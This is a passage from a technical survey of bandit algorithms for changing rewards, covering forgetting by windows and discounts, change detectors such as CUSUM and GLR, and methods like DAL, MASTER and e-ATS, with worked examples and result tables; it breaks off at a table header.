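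Qi, Guo and Zhu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved similar results for versions that draw from a normal distribution, which suits rewards other than success and failure. The distribution is centred on S/N with variance 4σ²/N, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. This is four times the standard variance, which makes the proof easier. When the number of changes is known, the regret is of order √(MT) ln T with a window and √(MT) (ln T)^(3/2) with discounting.

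These bounds describe how regret grows but give almost no information about its size. The bound for the windowed version contains the factor e¹¹, about 60,000, and the bound for the discounted version contains e¹⁷, about 24 million. For rewards of 0 or 1, the windowed bound exceeds the total number of rounds unless the window is longer than about 300 million rounds. Qi and colleagues leave open whether the large constants come from the algorithms or only from the proof.

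Simulations are more informative here. One of theirs had five actions, normally distributed rewards and five stable phases in 100,000 rounds. The total regret was:

| Version of Thompson sampling | Standard variance | Four times the variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No forgetting | 333,835 | 305,064 |
| Window | 83,731 | 83,150 |
| Discounting | 41,790 | 52,909 |

Discounting cut the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling by 87%, and a window cut it by 75%. The extra variance that helped the proof made the discounted version perform worse. Discounting can bring a neglected action's count N close to zero, which already makes its variance very large.

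The ranking depends on the type of reward. When each reward was either a success or a failure, the windowed version was among the best policies. Qi and colleagues gave the forgetting methods an advantage by using the true number of phases, which is rarely known in practice, to set the window and the discount.

Fiandri and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong window on a problem with ten actions and four phases over T = 50,000 rounds. Their windows ranged from T^0.2, about 9 rounds, to T^0.8, about 5,700. The shortest window cannot hold one result for each action, and it led to much more exploration and higher regret. The Beta version did best with the recommended window of 4√(T ln T), about 2,900 rounds, while the Gaussian version did best with 5,700. During the first phase, ordinary Thompson sampling beat every policy with forgetting. The windowed Beta version overtook it at about round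 12,000, soon after the first change.

### Combining a window with a discount

An older algorithm, f-dsw TS, uses both kinds of forgetting (Cavenaghi, Sottocornola and colleagues, 2021, *Non Stationary Multi-Armed Bandit*). It keeps two Beta distributions for each action, one based on the action's discounted history and one on its last n pulls. For each action, the learner draws a rate from both distributions and combines the two draws with a function f, which can be the minimum, maximum or mean. It then takes the action with the highest combined value.

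The window here counts each action's own pulls, so an action's old observations don't expire while the learner isn't choosing it. Only the discounted distribution widens with time, which leads the learner to try neglected actions again.

The choice of f determines which changes the learner follows quickly. After A's fall, its recent results soon look poor while its discounted history still looks good. The minimum uses the recent results, so the learner drops A early. But if B improves, the minimum keeps B's estimate low until its discounted history catches up. With the maximum, the learner takes up an improved action quickly but takes longer to drop one that has got worse.

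Cavenaghi and colleagues compared the three versions with other forms of Thompson sampling in artificial environments. These included a sudden fall in the best action's reward, a sudden rise in an inferior action's reward, random sudden and incremental drift, and no change at all. At least one version beat the alternatives in these tests. This is a lenient standard, since a user must choose f before knowing what kind of change will come.

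The version of f-dsw TS that uses the minimum did best in all four tests on real data, which covered crimes in Baltimore, insect species, local web news and microbes in tropical air. These results are better evidence for favoring a single version. But the comparison is from 2021 and included only policies based on Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show how f-dsw TS would rank against windowed UCB or the newer methods.

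### Valuing information by how long it lasts

Windows and discounts correct a learner's estimate of the current rates, but they don't show whether a trial is worth making. Thompson sampling had this problem in the earlier coin example, where it kept tossing a coin whose bias would probably be replaced before the next round.

Liu and colleagues proposed predictive sampling for this problem. The learner randomly draws a possible sequence of future rewards, rather than a set of current success rates. It then calculates the reward it would expect from each action now if that sequence were true, and takes the action with the highest value.

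Suppose the learner in the coin example draws a future in which the second, unreliable coin lands heads in the next round. There is a 99% chance that the coin will have been replaced by then, so the draw raises the expected payoff of tossing it now only from 50 cents to 50.5 cents. Even if the previous toss was also heads, the expected payoff is about 51 cents. The learner therefore always takes the first coin, which pays 99 cents on average.

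If reward rates never change, an endless sequence of future rewards reveals each action's true rate. Sampling such a sequence is then equivalent to sampling a rate, so predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

Liu and colleagues argue that windowed and discounted Thompson sampling share the original flaw because they also choose by sampling current rates. But the coin example exaggerates the problem for them. A windowed learner without a model of the replacements would treat the second coin as an ordinary coin that lands heads half the time. With a window of 200 rounds, it would toss that coin in about 1% of rounds or fewer, compared with about half for a learner with an exact model of them.

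Predictive sampling needs a model of how rates change. Liu and colleagues could compute it exactly for one class of bandits with normally distributed rewards and used an approximation for a more complex class. In their simulations, both versions beat Thompson sampling and other algorithms designed for changing rewards. A user who doesn't know how rates drift would have to estimate that first, which is a similar problem to choosing a window, but harder.

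### Forgetting on measured data

The November 2026 paper *NCCL-BOT* also tested discounted versions of softmax and UCB1 over 100 rounds, using measured times for 154 combinations of operation, number of machines and message size. The tests included a stationary stream, an abrupt one in which the fastest and slowest settings swapped at round 50, and a gradual one in which the probability that they were swapped rose from 0 to 1 between rounds 35 and 65.

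The researchers used separate training data to choose γ. They chose 0.85 for softmax, an effective memory of about seven rounds, and 0.995 for UCB1, an effective memory of 200 rounds, which is twice the length of the run. The table gives the average time lost relative to an oracle that always used the fastest setting.

| Policy | Stationary | Abrupt | Gradual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.93% | 31.57% | 31.99% |
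| Softmax, γ = 0.85 | 1.07% | 5.96% | 13.11% |
| UCB1 | 1.00% | 6.60% | 10.93% |
| UCB1, γ = 0.995 | 1.16% | 5.88% | 10.68% |
| Fixed choice from NCCL's own model | 5.99% | 45.01% | 44.60% |

For softmax, discounting made results 0.14 percentage points worse in the stationary stream and about 26 points better in the abrupt one. If all changes were like this swap, discounting would help on average once about one run in 180 contained one. For UCB1, results were 0.16 points worse in the stationary stream and 0.72 points better in the abrupt one, so nearly one run in five would need to contain a swap. These ratios are rough because the stationary figures come from a slightly different simulation, which also includes the slow first uses of each setting.

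Discounting helped softmax less in the gradual stream than in the abrupt one. While the gradual stream switches back and forth between the two settings, a learner with a memory of seven rounds follows switches that soon reverse. In the worst 1% of combinations, discounted softmax still lost at least 58% in the gradual stream, compared with about 16% in the abrupt one.

UCB1 gained little partly because this version already gave older results less weight. After 100 pulls, a new result moved its estimate about five times as much as it would move a plain average. Discounting affected only the pull counts. The researchers did not run UCB1 with a plain average on the changing streams, so it is unclear how much of its resilience comes from this estimator. The swap also favours UCB1, because the learner has hardly tried the new best setting, which therefore has a large bonus.

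EXP3 and three related policies, all designed for the worst possible reward sequences, did poorly, losing between 30% and 45% in the abrupt stream. Their guarantees cover arbitrary changes but permit large losses early on, and 100 rounds were too few for the guarantees to become useful.

A simpler form of forgetting did better than discounting in the abrupt stream. It updates the average of the chosen setting by

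new average = (1 − η) × old average + η × reward,

so that each new result always has the same weight, η. UCB1 with this rule lost 4.38% with η = 0.1 and 2.92% with η = 0.2. The researchers had picked 0.2 on the same data that they used for the test, so the result for 0.1, which they chose on training data, is the fairer one. In the gradual stream, all the UCB1 variants lost between 9.1% and 10.9%.

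All these results come from runs with at most one change in 100 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds or more, even UCB1's modified average would respond more and more slowly, and a 200-round memory would no longer cover the whole run. *NCCL-BOT* therefore recommends the constant-weight rule for learners that run for a long time, but does not test it in runs that long.

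## How can a learner detect that rewards have changed?

A learner with a change detector keeps all its results until they suggest that the rewards have changed, whereas forgetting discards old results at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. The learner stores a separate history for each action. After every pull, it tests whether the newest results for that action differ from the older ones. If the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the detector raises an alarm, and the learner deletes its old results and starts again.

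A local restart clears only the history of the action that triggered the alarm, while a global restart clears every action's history. When A falls from 90% to 30%, a local restart keeps the results for B, which are still valid. A global restart makes more sense if one cause tends to change several actions at once.

### Testing for a shift

The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") goes back to a 1954 paper on industrial inspection. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, adapted it to bandits. Their version averages an action's first few results to get a baseline u, then updates two sums with each new result y:

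rise = max(0, rise + y − u − ε)

fall = max(0, fall + u − y − ε)

The alarm comes when either sum reaches a threshold h. The allowance ε pulls both sums back towards zero while nothing changes. Suppose A's baseline is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. Before the change, an average result would lower the second sum by 0.1. After A's rate falls to 30%, an average result raises that sum by 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, so with a threshold of 9.2, the alarm comes after about 19 pulls.

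That threshold is ln 10,000, close to the value Liu and colleagues suggest for a run of 10,000 rounds with one change. Raising the threshold lengthens the detection delay proportionally but cuts the expected number of false alarms exponentially. Choosing ε is harder because their analysis assumes that every change is at least 3ε, so the user has to know roughly how small a change to expect.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test doesn't need this. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, use a version for rewards between 0 and 1. It tries every way of splitting an action's n results into the first s and the remaining n − s, and takes the largest value:

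GLR(n) = max over s of [ s × kl(a, c) + (n − s) × kl(b, c) ].

Here a is the average of the first s results, b is the average of the rest, and c is the average of all n. The function kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success rates,

kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)),

which is zero when x = y and grows as they move apart. The expression in brackets therefore measures how much better two success rates explain the history than a single rate does. The practical rule is to raise an alarm when GLR(n) reaches ln(n^1.5/δ), where a smaller δ means fewer false alarms.

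Suppose A's history holds 1,000 results with an average of 90%, and δ is 0.01. After 15 more pulls with an average of 30%, the overall average is 0.891. Splitting the history at the change point gives

1,000 × kl(0.9, 0.891) + 15 × kl(0.3, 0.891) ≈ 0.4 + 14.6 = 15.06.

The threshold is 1.5 ln 1,015 + ln 100 = 14.99, so the alarm goes off. After 14 pulls the statistic would have been 14.08, just too low to set it off. The number of pulls needed varies from run to run because results fluctuate around their average rate.

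In the same example, a plain average needed 1,000 pulls to fall to B's level, and a window of 200 needed 100. A long stable period adds little delay to detection, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of n. With 100,000 old results, the GLR test needs only 22 pulls at the new rate. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the original 15 pulls to only 18.

The size of the change matters much more. If A fell only to 80%, the test would need about 630 pulls to detect it. Besson and colleagues show that the delay in detecting a shift of size Δ is of order (1/Δ²) ln(1/δ), provided the history also holds about that many results from before the change.

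There is no proof that the practical threshold, ln(n^1.5/δ), keeps the probability of a false alarm below δ for this version of the test, so setting δ to 0.01 does not guarantee at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. Besson and colleagues proved that a higher threshold keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below δ, but in the example it would delay the alarm to about 50 pulls. Based on simulations, they judged it too cautious and recommend keeping only its leading term, which is the practical threshold used here.

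### Why a change in B takes longer to find

The 15 pulls take about 15 rounds because the learner takes A nearly all the time. If A stays at 90% and B rises from 60% to 100%, the GLR test needs 28 new results for B to detect the change when it has 100 old ones. With only 20 old results, it needs 46 new ones, because the estimate of B's old rate is less precise.

The learner may take a very long time to collect those results, because every action needs its own detector and each round supplies a result to only one of them. Liu and colleagues call this problem "insufficient samples". In the earlier example, Thompson sampling tried B about once in 10,500 rounds, which leaves the detector with almost nothing to test. UCB1 tried B often enough to find a rise this large without a detector.

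Forced exploration solves this by making the learner try every action on a schedule, whatever it currently believes. If the learner tries B only when forced to, then

detection delay ≈ results needed × rounds between forced trials.

With one forced trial in 100 rounds, the 28 results take about 2,800 rounds. More frequent trials shorten the delay, but each trial of B costs 0.3 successes while A is still better. After the rise, the learner loses 0.1 successes in every round until the alarm. For a rise after 10,000 stable rounds, the two losses are roughly:

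| Rounds between forced trials of B | Successes lost to trials before the rise | Detection delay in rounds | Successes lost during the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| 33 | 91 | 920 | 92 |
| 100 | 30 | 2,800 | 280 |

The total is lowest, at about 183, with one trial every 33 rounds. If the stable period were four times as long, the best gap between trials would roughly double, which is why the share of forced trials in published schedules shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

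Liu and colleagues put all the costs of detection into one bound. Let M be the number of changes in T rounds, F the expected number of false alarms, D the average detection delay, and α the share of rounds that go to random forced trials of the K actions. The expected number of wrong pulls of any one action is then at most about

(M + F) × 4 ln T / Δ² + M × D + αT/K,

where Δ is the action's smallest gap to the best one. The first term is the cost of relearning after each restart, whether the alarm was right or wrong. The other two are the cost of late alarms and the cost of forced trials.

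Forced trials can lose more successes than they save. Besson and colleagues generated random problems with five actions, 20,000 rounds and up to six changes. They compared klUCB, a variant of UCB suited to successes and failures, with GLR-klUCB, which adds the GLR test and forced exploration. Plain klUCB lost 515 successes on average. GLR-klUCB lost 611 with its standard schedule, but only 252 with a tenth as many forced trials. Some of the random changes probably left the best action unchanged, and a learner gains nothing from detecting such changes.

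### Detection Augmented Learning

Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), which Gerogiannis and colleagues set out in October 2026, turns these parts into a general recipe. The user supplies a bandit algorithm designed for stable data, a change detector and a set of actions to monitor. DAL then works as follows:

1. It takes each monitored action once, adds each result to that action's history, and tests the history for a change.
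2. It runs the bandit algorithm for the rest of the cycle. The algorithm learns only from its own choices, so the forced trials don't disturb it.
3. If there is no alarm, it begins the next cycle with another set of forced trials.
4. If there is an alarm, it resets the algorithm, clears all histories and makes forced trials more frequent.

The detector can be the GLR test or the related generalized Shiryaev–Roberts test, which adds up the evidence from all possible splits instead of using only the split with the strongest evidence. The monitored set can be much smaller than the full set of actions. In a linear bandit with ten features and 100 actions, ten suitably chosen actions are enough, because any change in the ten hidden weights that affects rewards must change the average reward of at least one of those ten actions.

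With E monitored actions and no context, the share of forced rounds after k − 1 restarts is

α = √(kE) / (2√T ln² T),

so one cycle lasts about E/α rounds. The ideal schedule would depend on the number of changes, which nobody knows in advance. DAL uses the number of alarms so far as a stand-in, an idea it shares with GLR-klUCB. After three alarms, k is 4 and forced trials are twice as frequent as at the start.

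The regret theorem carries the bandit algorithm's guarantee over to changing data. If the algorithm's regret in n stable rounds is at most R(n), and there are M changes, then DAL's dynamic regret is at most of order

(M + 1) × R(T/(M + 1)) + √(E(M + 1)T),

leaving out logarithms and the size of the largest gap between actions. The first term is the regret of starting afresh in each of M + 1 equal stable phases, and the second pays for forced exploration. If R(n) is √n, for example, a million stable rounds cost 1,000. With nine changes, ten phases of 100,000 rounds cost about 316 each, or 3,160 in total.

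The theorem requires every change to shift the average reward of at least one monitored action by a detectable amount. It also requires changes to be far enough apart for DAL to detect one and then collect enough results to recognise the next.

The second condition is very hard to meet under the theorem's schedule. With two monitored actions, the first cycles last about 2.8√T ln² T rounds each. If the detector needs 20 results from before the first change, that change must come after about 57√T ln² T rounds, which is longer than the whole run unless T is above roughly 500 million. For shorter runs, the evidence for DAL comes from its experiments.

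### How DAL performs

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL in nine kinds of bandit problem, over 50,000 rounds with an average of about 9, 76 or 660 sudden changes, and also under slow drift. The changes could come closer together than the theorem allows. DAL had lower regret than its competitors, including windowed and discounted methods that need to know about the changes in advance. Its lead was largest when stable periods were long and narrowed when changes were frequent, because it missed more of them. On nine real datasets, which included news clicks, stock prices, sensor readings and Covid-19 treatments, DAL came first or close to it.

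Forced exploration probably contributed little to many of these results. In the linear problems, DAL monitored ten actions, and the formula gives an initial cycle of about 166,000 rounds. Even after nine restarts, a cycle would last about 52,000 rounds, longer than the run, so DAL would make its ten forced trials after each restart and hardly any others. Gerogiannis and colleagues used a practical version that also tests the results of the algorithm's own choices, and most of the evidence for its alarms must have come from those results. This version can still miss an improvement in an action that the algorithm has stopped taking.

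A separate experiment used only forced trials and compared two ways of choosing them. The first method tried the monitored actions in a fixed order. The second tried every action regularly but gave more trials to those whose histories already showed signs of a change. In runs of a million rounds, the average delay before detection, counting only detected changes, was 3,288 rounds with the second method and 7,482 with the first. The second method also detected an average of 13.9 of 15.7 changes, compared with 13.1 for the first, and reduced regret by 13%. In runs of 50,000 rounds, it again shortened the delay, but regret was about the same.

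DAL's main weakness is fast drift. To test this, Gerogiannis and colleagues moved the hidden weights by a small random step in every round. They compared DAL with WeightUCB, the discounting algorithm of Wang, Zhao and Zhou, and gave WeightUCB the total amount of drift in advance. With the smallest steps, WeightUCB's regret was 3.4 times DAL's in one type of problem and 7.3 times in another. When drift is slow, the weights barely change over a short period, so an occasional restart is enough.

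In linear bandits, where the weight vector had length at most 1, WeightUCB overtook DAL once the maximum step reached about 0.1. At that speed, a random walk covers a distance of 1 in roughly 140 rounds, so DAL's data can go out of date before its detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm. In a second type of problem, where the vector's length could be up to 3, WeightUCB overtook DAL at a maximum step of about 1. In a third, DAL stayed 3–4% ahead even at the largest steps tested. DAL's theorem covers only sudden changes, so these results are the main evidence on how it handles drift.

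### From known to unknown numbers of changes

Researchers began attaching change detectors to UCB in the mid-2000s, but without regret guarantees. In 2018, Liu and colleagues gave a general scheme called change-detection UCB and proved a regret bound for CUSUM-UCB, the version that uses the CUSUM detector. On click data for five Yahoo news articles, the regret of CUSUM-UCB grew roughly as T^0.69, while the regret of windowed and discounted UCB grew linearly with T. With 100 articles, the exponent for CUSUM-UCB rose to 0.85.

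Setting CUSUM-UCB's threshold and rate of forced exploration requires knowing the number of changes, and setting ε requires knowing the size of the smallest change. Besson and colleagues also found mistakes in the published analysis, which uses a standard inequality for a fixed number of observations even though the number is random.

Simulations showed how much the settings matter. In one problem with three actions, four changes and 100,000 rounds, CUSUM with ε = 0.05 restarted 38.5 times on average. M-UCB, which compares the two halves of a recent window, never restarted when the window held 200 results. Its regret was about 9,700 lost successes, four times that of klUCB, which ignores changes. GLR-klUCB restarted exactly four times and had a regret of 989, without needing the number or size of the changes as input. In another problem it found only two or three of the four changes, but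 its regret was still close to that of a windowed learner given the number of changes.

GLR-klUCB's guarantee holds only if changes are large and far apart. AdSwitch, published in 2019, doesn't need that condition and doesn't have to be given the number of changes. It stops using an action once the action looks worse than another, but returns to it at random times to check whether it has improved. For each check, it picks a size of change to look for, such as 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, and takes the action about 1/size² times in a row. AdSwitch takes the action 16 times as many times in a check for a change of 0.125 as in a check for 0.5, but it runs the longer check a quarter as often.

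This design makes the proof possible, but AdSwitch has to compare averages over a huge number of pairs of past intervals in every round, so its total computing time grows as T⁴, compared with T² for GLR-klUCB. Besson and colleagues could run only a simplified version, for 5,000 rounds. In one problem, this version lost 1,339 successes, compared with 199 for GLR-klUCB and 270 for plain klUCB.

### MASTER and the dispute over its guarantee

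Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, aimed for the same guarantee with almost any learning algorithm. Their method, the restarting algorithm MASTER mentioned earlier, runs many copies of the learning algorithm over different lengths of time. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, one copy covers the whole block. MASTER then divides the block into 16 slots of 64 rounds and starts a new copy in each slot with a probability of about 1/4. It schedules copies of other power-of-two lengths in the same way. In each round, the shortest scheduled copy makes the choice and learns from it, while the others pause. MASTER uses short copies to detect large changes quickly and long copies to detect small ones.

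MASTER checks whether rewards are consistent with what its base algorithm would guarantee on stable data, rather than running a detector for each action. One test triggers when a copy of the base algorithm has an average reward well above an earlier optimistic estimate of the best possible reward, which suggests that some action has improved. The other triggers when rewards are well below the optimistic estimates, which suggests that the favoured action has got worse. Wei and Luo proved that MASTER achieves the best possible rates of regret, up to logarithmic factors, for both sudden changes and slow drift.

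The October 2026 paper on DAL includes MASTER in its experiments but not in its comparison of guarantees. It gives two reasons and, for each, cites earlier work by three of the same researchers.

The first reference is to Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, who examined MASTER's thresholds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test statistic can exceed 1. The thresholds, however, are at least

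54(log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T for the first test and 18(log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T for the second.

In a run of 100,000 rounds, the thresholds for the two tests are about 35 and 11.5, so neither test can raise an alarm, however the rewards change. The paper puts the minimum run length at 1.24 billion rounds, the point at which the first threshold drops to 1. By the same arithmetic, the second test could in principle raise an alarm after about 80 million rounds. These are best cases. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a bandit with two actions, the paper's minimum is 143 billion rounds.

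The regret bound has a similar problem. With all its constants and logarithms included, it exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. Even a learner that earns no reward has regret of at most T, so the bound is uninformative for any shorter run.

Simulations confirmed the result for the thresholds. Across 4,000 runs of 100,000 rounds in each setting, MASTER never declared a change. With ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size, GLR-klUCB declared 8.3 on average. MASTER performed about as well as a learner that restarted at random in 5% of rounds. UCB and klUCB with a GLR detector but no forced exploration did even better than GLR-klUCB on these changes. Several actions often changed at once, so the learner could probably detect many of the changes from its favourite action's results.

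In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. At the start of each block, MASTER in effect tosses a biased coin for every slot to decide whether a copy of its base algorithm starts there. One lemma uses these tosses to limit how long a change can last before a copy of the right length reveals it. The lemma assumes that the odds of each toss stay the same, given that the block is still running. But a block ends early if a test raises an alarm, and alarms depend on which copies have run. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that conditioning on the block still running therefore changes the odds and makes the tosses dependent on one another. Dropping the condition doesn't help, they add, because a new block divides time into different slots. They doubt that there is an easy repair.

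The objection seems less conclusive than the paper on DAL implies by calling the published proof invalid. Whether a block is still running when a slot begins depends only on earlier rounds. The toss for the new slot does not affect those rounds, so conditioning on this alone should not change the odds of the toss. A narrower problem may remain, because another condition in the lemma can involve an estimate made in the slot's first round, which may depend on the toss. *DARLING* also gives no example in which MASTER's regret exceeds the bound. The guarantee is therefore unsettled. Even if the proof is sound, though, the thresholds rule out alarms in runs of ordinary length, so the case against using MASTER in practice does not depend on the guarantee.

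## When should a learner react to a possible change, and when should it wait?

Noise alone will often make the learner restart if the alarm threshold is low. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms, but the learner then keeps taking the wrong action for longer after a real change. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore describe a detector by its chance of a false alarm over the whole run and its latency, the number of results within which it almost always detects a real change.

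### What each mistake costs

In the A/B example, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 60%. A false alarm makes UCB1 forget that B is worse. To relearn this, it pulls B about 80 times over roughly the next 1,080 rounds, which loses 24 successes. If A's rate really does fall to 30%, each round of delay in reacting loses 0.3 successes, so one false alarm loses as many successes as 80 rounds of delay.

When the favourite action changes by a large amount, a stricter alarm adds little delay. Cutting the GLR test's δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the delay from 15 pulls to 18, which loses 0.9 successes per change. If it also cut false alarms from one in 10,000 rounds to one in 100,000, it would save about 0.002 successes per round. The stricter setting would then be better unless drops this large in A's success rate happened more often than about once in 420 rounds.

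A stricter test delays detection longer when the learner rarely tries the action that changed. If B's success rate rises from 60% to 100%, the stricter test needs 34 new results instead of 28. With one forced trial of B every 33 rounds, the six extra results take about 200 rounds, and the learner loses 20 successes in that time. The stricter test is then better only if such rises happen less often than about once in 9,000 rounds.

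### Real changes that need no reaction

Suppose A falls from 90% to 80% and the GLR test correctly detects the change. A is still the best action by 20 percentage points, so a restart loses about 28 successes in new trials of B without finding a better action.

Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, argue that the total number of reward changes is a pessimistic measure of difficulty. They count only S, the number of times a different action becomes the best one. Their algorithm, ArmSwitch, has dynamic regret of order √(KT(S + 1)) over T rounds with K actions, ignoring logarithms, and doesn't need S as an input. Suppose there are two actions, 100,000 rounds and 100 reward changes, but action A remains the best throughout. Then S is 0 and this rate gives about 450, while counting every change would give about 4,500.

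ArmSwitch is based on AdSwitch and, like it, drops actions that look worse but occasionally tries them again. It picks at random from a "good" set of actions that could still be the best, and restarts only when this set is empty. A stays in the good set after a fall to 80% because B never beats it, but after a fall to 30%, a trial of B eventually removes A from the set and the learner restarts.

The random choice matters because rates can change during a comparison. If A and B both dropped from 90% to 30% halfway through an interval, and the learner had taken A mostly in the first half and B mostly in the second, A's average would look much better than B's. ArmSwitch avoids this error by comparing actions only over rounds in which it could have picked either, with known probabilities.

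Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, go further and ignore even some changes of the best action. They say that an action a has significant regret if there is an interval, from round s₁ to round s₂, in which

Σ (μₜ* − μₜ(a)) ≥ √(K(s₂ − s₁)).

The left side is the reward lost by taking a throughout the interval. The right side is roughly what a learner has to lose anyway to explore K actions for that long. A significant shift occurs once every action has had significant regret since the last such shift. Until then, at least one action is still good enough to keep taking. (Suk and Kpotufe call such an action "safe", but it has nothing to do with the costly safe action in the factory example.)

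With two actions and a constant gap Δ, the inequality holds after about 2/Δ² rounds. B already had significant regret from when A was ahead, so a significant shift occurs about 22 rounds after A falls to 30% and trails B by 0.3. If A recovers before then, the dip doesn't count as a significant shift. If A falls only to 55%, the gap is 0.05 and the shift occurs after about 800 rounds.

Frequent small swaps also produce few significant shifts. If A and B traded places every 10 rounds with a gap of 0.05, each would earn an average of 0.025 less per round than the best action. The first significant shift would come after about 3,200 rounds and about 320 changes of best action.

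Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, eliminates actions in a similar way but sometimes starts a "replay", in which it tries all actions again for m rounds. A replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(mn) in the nth round after the last restart. At n = 10,000, that is 1 in 800 for a 64-round replay and 1 in 3,200 for a 1,024-round replay. Like AdSwitch's checks, short replays are meant to detect large gaps, and the rarer long ones small gaps.

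META's regret is at most a constant times log³ T · √(K(L + 1)T), where L is the number of significant shifts. For 100,000 rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 1,500, so the bound exceeds the number of rounds unless the constant is tiny. A modified threshold reduces this factor to about 30 for two actions. These results are therefore useful mainly for defining which changes matter, rather than for estimating regret in runs of ordinary length.

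*Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) extends the idea to an unlimited supply of actions. Suk and Kpotufe left open a harder problem, in which the learner must compete with every sequence of actions, however many switches it contains. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (2026) studies the version of this problem in which an opponent fixes all rewards in advance.

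### Evidence that stays valid over time

A learner that runs an ordinary 5% significance test for change after every result will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, in this case that an action's success rate has not changed. It starts at 1 and is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer decides to stop.

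A learner can track the evidence for a change with a score that, while nothing has changed, behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Ville's inequality, from 1939, shows that the chance of such a fortune ever reaching 1/α times its starting value is at most α. If the learner raises an alarm when the score reaches 20 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the learner watches.

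To test whether A's success rate has fallen from 90% to 30%, the learner can multiply its evidence of a fall by 0.7/0.1 = 7 after each failure and by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 after each success. While the rate is still 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Once the rate is 30%, the expected multiplier is 5.

This simple version fails if the change comes late. After 1,000 pulls at 90%, the evidence is so small that it would take about 770 pulls at 30% to raise it to 20. A practical e-process therefore spreads its starting stake over many possible change points, so some of the stake is still untouched when the change comes.

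*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) compares this lifetime limit with the more common practice of setting an average time to the first false alarm. A long average still allows frequent early alarms. For example, an alarm that goes off in round 1 half of the time, and otherwise in round 20,000, has an average of about 10,000 rounds. A related tool, the e-detector, limits early alarms. With a threshold of b, its chance of a false alarm by round t is at most t/b, so b = 10,000 allows at most a 1% chance by round 100. This limit grows with time, which suits a learner that will restart many times, while the lifetime limit of an e-process suits a decision that the learner makes only once.

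### How e-ATS combines a long and a short memory

*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, October 2026) uses e-processes to decide when a learner may start to forget. Its policy, e-ATS, keeps two Beta distributions for each action. One, the long memory, counts all of the action's results. The other, the short memory, discounts older results and has an effective length of 200 rounds.

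At first, only the long memory affects the learner's choices. For each action, the learner draws a rate from this memory's distribution, or uses the distribution's mean if the draw is lower. It then takes the action with the highest value. This method is optimistic Thompson sampling, the "anchor" of the title.

Meanwhile, e-ATS measures the evidence that each action's rate has changed. For a possible change point j in the action's history, it calculates

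Lⱼ = m(results before j) × m(results from j on) / m(all results).

Here m is the average probability of the results when every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For S successes and F failures, m equals the beta function B(1 + S, 1 + F). For example, if an action gives ten successes and then ten failures, splitting the results between the two runs gives an L of about 32,000.

Testing every possible split would be slow, so e-ATS uses splits at the action's pulls 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 and so on, each about 25% later than the one before. It gives the jth split a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)) and adds up the weighted values of L, counting each split it has not reached yet as 1. The sum is an e-process. When the sum reaches K/α, the action's short memory can influence choices from then on.

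Gulati and colleagues set α to 0.05, so with two actions the threshold is 40. If action A falls from 90% to 30% after 1,000 pulls, the evidence reaches 40 after about 41 more pulls. The nearest earlier split is at pull 888, so the part of the history treated as new includes 113 results from before the change. If the change had come exactly at that split, about 12 pulls would have been enough.

This permission is permanent, but a second measure, a relevance score between 0 and 1, controls how much the short memory counts. The learner calculates the score from the long memory's average prediction error over about the last √T pulls. If the long memory starts to predict well again, the score falls and the short memory counts for less. Even a score of 0.1 gives the short memory about half the weight.

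The guarantee assumes that each action's success rate is drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and never changes. Under this assumption, the probability that e-ATS ever chooses differently from its anchor is at most α. The two policies make identical choices until some action's evidence reaches K/α. For each of the K actions, the chance of this ever happening is at most α/K, so the chance that it happens for any of them is at most α.

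This is an average over the random rates, so the chance could exceed α for a particular pair of rates, such as 90% and 60%. The theorem also doesn't limit regret after the learner leaves the anchor. Because e-ATS makes no forced trials, a change in an action it rarely takes may never produce enough evidence.

In simulations of the model that the guarantee assumes, at least one action crossed the threshold in no more than 4 of 4,000 runs (0.1%) in each of three settings, compared with the 5% that the guarantee allows. In a separate test with 1,820 stable environments, e-ATS gave permission to only one action, and its mean regret per round was 0.0116, the same as the anchor's. When the evidence gate was removed, the relevance score could take effect from the start, and regret was 0.0294.

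### Why the evidence gate helped in one test and hurt in another

Gulati and colleagues then ran two sets of simulations with changing rates. The "registered" suite, for which they fixed the main comparison before the evaluation, contained 16,380 environments with 4 to 64 actions and nine kinds of change. The "replay" suite contained 4,500 runs with 4 or 32 actions, based on nine kinds of environment from earlier literature. The table gives mean regret per round.

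| Policy | Registered suite | Replay suite |
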